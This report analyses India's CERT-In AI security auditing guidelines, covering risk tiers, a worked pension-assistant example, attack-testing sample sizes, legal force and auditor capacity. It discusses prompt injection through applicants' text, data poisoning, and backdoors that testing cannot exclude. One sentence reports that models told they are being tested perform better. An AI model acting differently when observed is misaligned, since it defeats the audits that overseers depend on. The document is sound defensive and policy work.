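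CERT-In's most detailed text on the subject is its 107-page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines*, published on 4 November 2026. A sub-group of CERT-In's working group on Indian standards for cybersecurity auditing prepared the guidelines. According to The Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), they cover AI that organisations in India develop, buy or operate, as well as AI that processes Indian data or serves Indian users. They apply whether the model is built in-house, open-weight or rented through an online interface. They exclude purely rule-based software and treat academic research differently from systems that enter a pilot or production.

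An organisation scores each system from one to four on eight risk factors. The composite score places the system in one of four tiers, which determine how much scrutiny the system requires.

| Tier | Main assurance |
|---|---|
| 1, Low | Self-assessment or a basic internal review |
| 2, Moderate | Formal documentation, and an independent audit at least once a year by a firm on CERT-In's approved list |
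| 3, High | A fuller risk and impact assessment, an independent audit and security testing |
| 4, Critical | The most intensive assurance, including continuous monitoring and red-team exercises |

A system moves into a higher tier, whatever its score, if it has privileged access to production environments (the live systems an organisation depends on) or if nobody can reliably stop it, roll back its actions or put it into a safe state.

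The audit has nine domains: governance; data quality and privacy; model risk management; bias and fairness; explainability; security against attacks; monitoring and drift; human oversight; and suppliers. Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, reports that enterprises should cover all nine whatever their tier. But The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, an opinion article by the cybersecurity specialist Subimal Bhattacharjee, says that low-risk systems need only governance and security. This difference would considerably change the amount of work for a small firm with one chatbot.

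Evidence of an attack could turn up in several domains, although only one has attacks in its title. Altered labels fall under data quality, a swapped weights file may come from a supplier, and fraud that gets past a model may first appear as drift. If the fairness specialist finds that a benefits model rejects most applicants from one district, the cause could be biased records or deliberate poisoning. The specialists therefore need to compare their findings before any signs off.

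For generative AI and agents, an auditor would also examine prompt injection, unintended data disclosure, tool permissions, approval steps, logs and the ability to intervene. Organisations should be able to trace training data, prompts and configuration changes throughout a system's life and have an independent party verify them. Traceability is the most useful requirement against poisoning because an investigator could find out who changed a label and when.

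The 180-day minimum for keeping logs is too short for a yearly audit, because an organisation that keeps them only that long would have lost about half the year's logs by then. A bank should keep the history of its training data for at least as long as it uses the model.

### Classifying a state's pension assistant

In the earlier example, state government officers use a language model to check applications for the widows' pension, which a hypothetical 300,000 women receive. The model can read files but not change records.

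1. The department checks whether the system is in scope. It is, because the assistant uses a trained model. A simple program that compares income with the legal limit would not be.
2. It scores the inherent risk, which is the risk before it counts any safeguards. Existing controls do not automatically justify a lower tier, and missing information is not in itself a reason for a low score.
3. It adds up the scores and looks up the tier.
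4. It checks whether either override applies.

The Legal 500 lists seven of the eight factors. The scores below are invented and based on the assumption that a higher number always means more risk.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of possible harm | 4 | A widow who is wrongly refused may have no other income |
| Autonomy | 2 | The assistant advises and an officer decides |
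| Sensitivity of data | 4 | Aadhaar numbers, bank accounts and family details |
| Scale of impact | 3 | 300,000 pensioners in one state |
| Exposure | 3 | Any applicant can put a file in front of the model |
| Reversibility | 2 | The department can pay arrears, but late |
| Ability to assess the system | 3 | The model's developer does not disclose its training data |

These scores add up to 21, and the eighth factor would bring the total to between 22 and 25. A real department would have to use the official bands in section 5 of the guidelines. For illustration, suppose the composite is a plain sum and the bands are roughly equal: 8 to 13 for Low, 14 to 19 for Moderate, 20 to 25 for High and 26 to 32 for Critical. The assistant would then be rated High whatever its eighth score.

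A department that wanted a lighter assessment could score the same assistant lower. It might give exposure a 1 because only officers can log in, autonomy a 1 because an officer always decides, and reversibility a 1 because the department can pay arrears. With 2 for harm, 3 for data, 2 for scale and 2 for the ability to assess, the seven scores total 12. If the eighth factor also gets a 1, the total is 13. The assistant is then Low under the same invented bands, and the department may assess it without an outside auditor.

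The exposure score is the least justified of these. Prompt injection does not require the attacker to log in, so the department should consider whose text reaches the model, which includes that of anyone who applies. The autonomy score is more debatable. An officer's approval could count as part of the design, which lowers the score, or as a safeguard, which the initial classification should leave out.

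If the department gives the assistant a tool for editing bank details in the live pension database, that looks like privileged access to a production environment, so the tier can rise regardless of the score. The second override depends partly on timing. Staff can restore the old account numbers from a backup before payday, but restoring them later does not recover money already sent to a fraudster. The department can avoid the higher tier by removing the tool, which gives it a reason to choose the safer design.

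### How many attacks an auditor needs to try

"Test for prompt injection" can mean ten attempts or ten thousand. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, an auditor who sees no success needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

It therefore takes about 300 failed attacks to support a claim that less than 1% of attacks succeed, and about 3,000 to support a claim of less than 0.1%. Software can run either number of attacks against a pension assistant in a day.

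The formula makes the system look safer than it is if the auditor's attacks are weaker than a criminal's. An auditor who copies 300 old prompts from a public list mostly measures whether the developer trained against that list. A better test lets the attacker see each answer and try again, and reports in how many scenarios an attack succeeded within, say, ten or a hundred attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 did far worse over a hundred attempts than over one, so the choice of measure can decide whether a system passes.

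Clean test results cannot rule out a backdoor. If an imported model's training data is secret, an accurate audit report would record backdoors as "not excluded" and describe how much damage a backdoor could do with the system's permissions.

A yearly audit also examines only the versions that exist at the time, so if a supplier changes its model every month, most versions will never be audited. *Cert-In makes annual cybersecurity audit mandatory for companies* (Aryan, 2025) reports that CERT-In's general audit rules require a new third-party audit after every major change to a company's infrastructure or applications. Replacing the model inside a loan-approval system is surely a major change, even if the supplier calls it routine. Contracts should require the supplier to announce such changes beforehand so that the buyer can rerun the automated attacks before accepting the new version.

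### Whom the guidelines bind

CERT-In often uses mandatory language in the guidelines but does not state what legal force they have. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out that the guidelines do not identify the legal provision behind them, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them. Mint reports that they are legally binding only on auditors approved by CERT-In, not on companies that build or use AI. An unnamed official told the newspaper that the guidelines are for auditors to use when they examine a large company's AI systems, and that they "remain firmly for security audits".

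The six-hour reporting duty and the 180-day rule for logs are exceptions. Both are based on CERT-In's 2022 directions, as Bhattacharjee notes, so they would bind organisations even if CERT-In withdrew the new document.

The guidelines may still affect companies indirectly. In July 2025 CERT-In made a yearly third-party cybersecurity audit mandatory for public and private organisations that own or operate digital systems. The document setting out this requirement does cite its legal basis, section 70B of the Information Technology Act and the rules of 2013, and states that it binds both the auditors and the organisations they audit. The audit types it lists include AI system audits, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence*. A company therefore has to hire an approved auditor each year, and an auditor who examines its AI has to follow the new guidelines.

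The main weakness is the scope of the yearly audit. AI systems are one item on a long list that also includes cloud security and source-code reviews, so a company might commission an audit that leaves out its models. The 2025 rules offer some protection, since an auditor who is refused access to something within the scope must record this in the report and tell CERT-In. But an auditor cannot notice that a system is missing if nobody has listed it. The inventory of AI systems is therefore the first thing to ask for, and Bhattacharjee also starts with it.

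Guidance can gain weight without a change in the law. Lawyers writing on Mondaq about an earlier CERT-In advisory from 2026 argued that regulators increasingly treat such texts as compliance benchmarks, and that CERT-In has previously required organisations to show that they follow relevant advisories. The same could happen here. If a bank loses customers' data through its chatbot after May 2027, the Data Protection Board will have to decide whether the bank's safeguards were reasonable. A bank that never classified the chatbot will find it hard to argue that they were. This will remain uncertain until a case is decided, and the Legal 500 advises companies not to treat every measure as an immediately enforceable duty.

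### Doubts about compliance

Bhattacharjee says the guidelines are well designed but doubts that companies will follow them. His best evidence is the six-hour rule. In early 2023, less than a year after it took effect, replies to right-to-information requests showed that only 15 entities had reported incidents on time. CERT-In said it had no data on overall compliance. In November 2023 the government exempted the agency from the Right to Information Act, so outsiders cannot easily check whether compliance has improved.

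Jibu Elias, who heads responsible computing in India at the Mozilla Foundation, told Mint that non-binding guidelines typically have little effect on any industry. He also thought these guidelines added nothing new to European and American work. The official replied that the standards match global ISO standards and set clear best practice. That answers the complaint about novelty, since a security standard is more useful when suppliers who also sell abroad already know it, but it doesn't address whether companies will follow guidelines that aren't binding.

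The 15 reports are a worrying but imperfect precedent. To file one, a company must disclose its own failure within six hours, in the middle of a crisis, whereas it can plan an audit and may have to buy one anyway for its regulator or customers. The guidelines will probably have some effect in finance, where the Reserve Bank and SEBI already require cybersecurity audits. They may have hardly any on an unregulated company that has never hired an auditor. Bhattacharjee cites a report that 47% of companies in the Nifty 100, a stock index of large companies, did not undertake regular cybersecurity audits or training in 2023.

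Money gives companies only a modest push. The maximum fine for defying CERT-In is ₹1 crore, while Bhattacharjee puts the average cost of an Indian data breach at ₹25.5 crore and the saving from red teaming and penetration testing at ₹2.47 crore. Suppose a test costs ₹20 lakh a year. It pays for itself if the chance of a breach in that year is above

0.2 / 2.47 ≈ 8%.

Many companies will believe, rightly or wrongly, that their own risk is lower. The estimated saving may also be too high, because firms that pay for red teams tend to be more careful in other ways. The calculation also omits losses suffered by customers, which are the main argument for making such testing compulsory.

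The four tiers create a loophole because a company that rates its own system Low may never need an outside auditor. An auditor who does review the system must check the rating, and if the auditor and the company disagree, the higher rating applies. Bhattacharjee suggests that CERT-In check a sample of Low ratings and publish examples for each sector. If 5% of Low ratings were badly wrong, a random check of just 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Companies would also know that their ratings might be checked.

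Bhattacharjee wants audits to test detection first, because none of the victims in October's agent incidents had noticed the intrusion. An auditor could test this cheaply by using a planted access key at night, or by relabelling a few dozen records in a copy of the training data, and seeing whether anyone reports it.

### Auditors and small firms

CERT-In had approved 200 auditing firms by July 2025, and the government counted 237 in March 2026. Nobody has published how many systems need an outside audit, so it is unclear whether 237 firms are enough. The 583 AI applications in the Reserve Bank's survey would give each firm two or three to audit. If 900 large companies each had three systems rated Moderate or above, each firm would have about 11 a year. Both workloads seem manageable.

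Auditors' skills are the tighter limit. Most of these firms built their business on finding flaws in networks and software, and an expert in firewalls may never have trained a model. Auditing fairness and explainability also requires statisticians and people who know lending or welfare. CERT-In has not said how many of the 237 firms can audit a high-risk AI system. If one in five could, those 47 firms would each have 57 audits a year in the example above, or more than one a week. Some would then be tempted to run a scanning tool and report only its output. Under the 2025 rules, auditors should not rely on tools alone, and their fee may not depend on the outcome, but neither rule addresses the lack of expertise.

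CERT-In could approve firms for AI audits separately, after a practical examination. It could give each applicant a model with a few hundred poisoned labels and a document assistant with a known weakness, and approve those who find the faults. Few firms would be approved at first, so they should audit Critical systems first.

Small firms get simplified treatment only for their lower-risk systems. Hindustan Times reports that High and Critical systems get no exemptions or relaxed standards, even if they come from small firms or start-ups. This seems right, since a five-person start-up whose model decides on loans for a large bank can do as much damage as a big supplier, and an attacker may choose it because it has no security staff. But the standards also impose costs on companies that may have no revenue yet.

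Bhattacharjee proposes subsidised audit vouchers and a shared audit of the supplier, so that a thousand users of one chatbot do not each pay for the same examination. In a hypothetical example, a thousand separate audits at ₹10 lakh each would cost ₹100 crore. One thorough ₹50 lakh audit of the supplier and a short ₹2 lakh check of each user's set-up would cost ₹20.5 crore in total.

The short check is still necessary because the supplier's audit may show that the chatbot resists most hidden instructions, but whether the chatbot can read the payroll depends on the user's own set-up. According to the Legal 500, suppliers' assurance reports are relevant evidence, but the business remains responsible for understanding its own use of the system.

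Government departments need different treatment, because fining one only moves public money between accounts. For the pension assistant, Bhattacharjee's suggestion that the Comptroller and Auditor General examine agencies' AI audits would matter more than a penalty, since the auditor's reports go before the legislature. He also calls procurement the cheapest way to secure compliance. If the state refused to buy any system rated Moderate or above without a current audit certificate, suppliers would comply whatever the guidelines' legal status.

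### From "no separate law" to a law in preparation

In November 2025 MeitY's committee wrote that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", given its assessment of the risks at the time. It thought existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer protection could deal with many of the problems if the authorities enforced them promptly. Sector regulators would govern particular uses of AI, and voluntary measures, some of which would later become compulsory, would cover new risks. However, the committee's long-term plan includes drafting new laws as risks and capabilities develop.

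The ministry changed course within a year. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still described India as having no comprehensive standalone AI law. But by early November 2026 MeitY had publicly acknowledged that it was working on a law, according to Elias. The official who spoke to Mint confirmed that the ministry was holding discussions with industry and called them "a completely separate matter" from the audit guidelines.

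Mint's report contains no draft text, consultation paper or timetable for the law. It mentions China's rule that generative AI services must undergo government security checks before launch, but neither Elias nor the official said that India would adopt the rule. Claims that the Indian law will require such checks should count as unconfirmed until the ministry publishes a proposal.

A compulsory test before launch would catch some weak products, such as a chatbot that reveals its confidential instructions to anyone who asks. It would do less against backdoors, or against reference documents that someone poisons after launch. The results may also make a model look better than it is if the model is told it is being tested, as Garg and colleagues found. Anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad without it ever being launched in India, so the duty to test would have to fall on whoever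 puts the model to use.

India may not need a new statute to make audits binding. Bhattacharjee wants CERT-In to issue formal directions for High and Critical systems, as it did for incident reports in 2022, and wants the sector regulators to adopt the guidelines for the companies they supervise. Either could happen sooner than an act of Parliament. The argument for waiting is that the guidelines are new and CERT-In has yet to show that enough auditors can apply them, so a binding rule would bring a rush of certificates from firms that have never tested a model. CERT-In could begin with Critical systems, which should be the fewest in number and the most harmful if they fail, and extend the duty as more auditors qualify.

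A statute would be more useful for questions that CERT-In's existing powers leave unclear. Parliament could decide whether a foreign developer must report that its AI agent has entered an Indian company's systems, and who compensates the company. It could also protect researchers who attack a model to report its flaws. At present, a student who tests a state's AI pension assistant without permission may not know whether she is committing an offence under the Information Technology Act.
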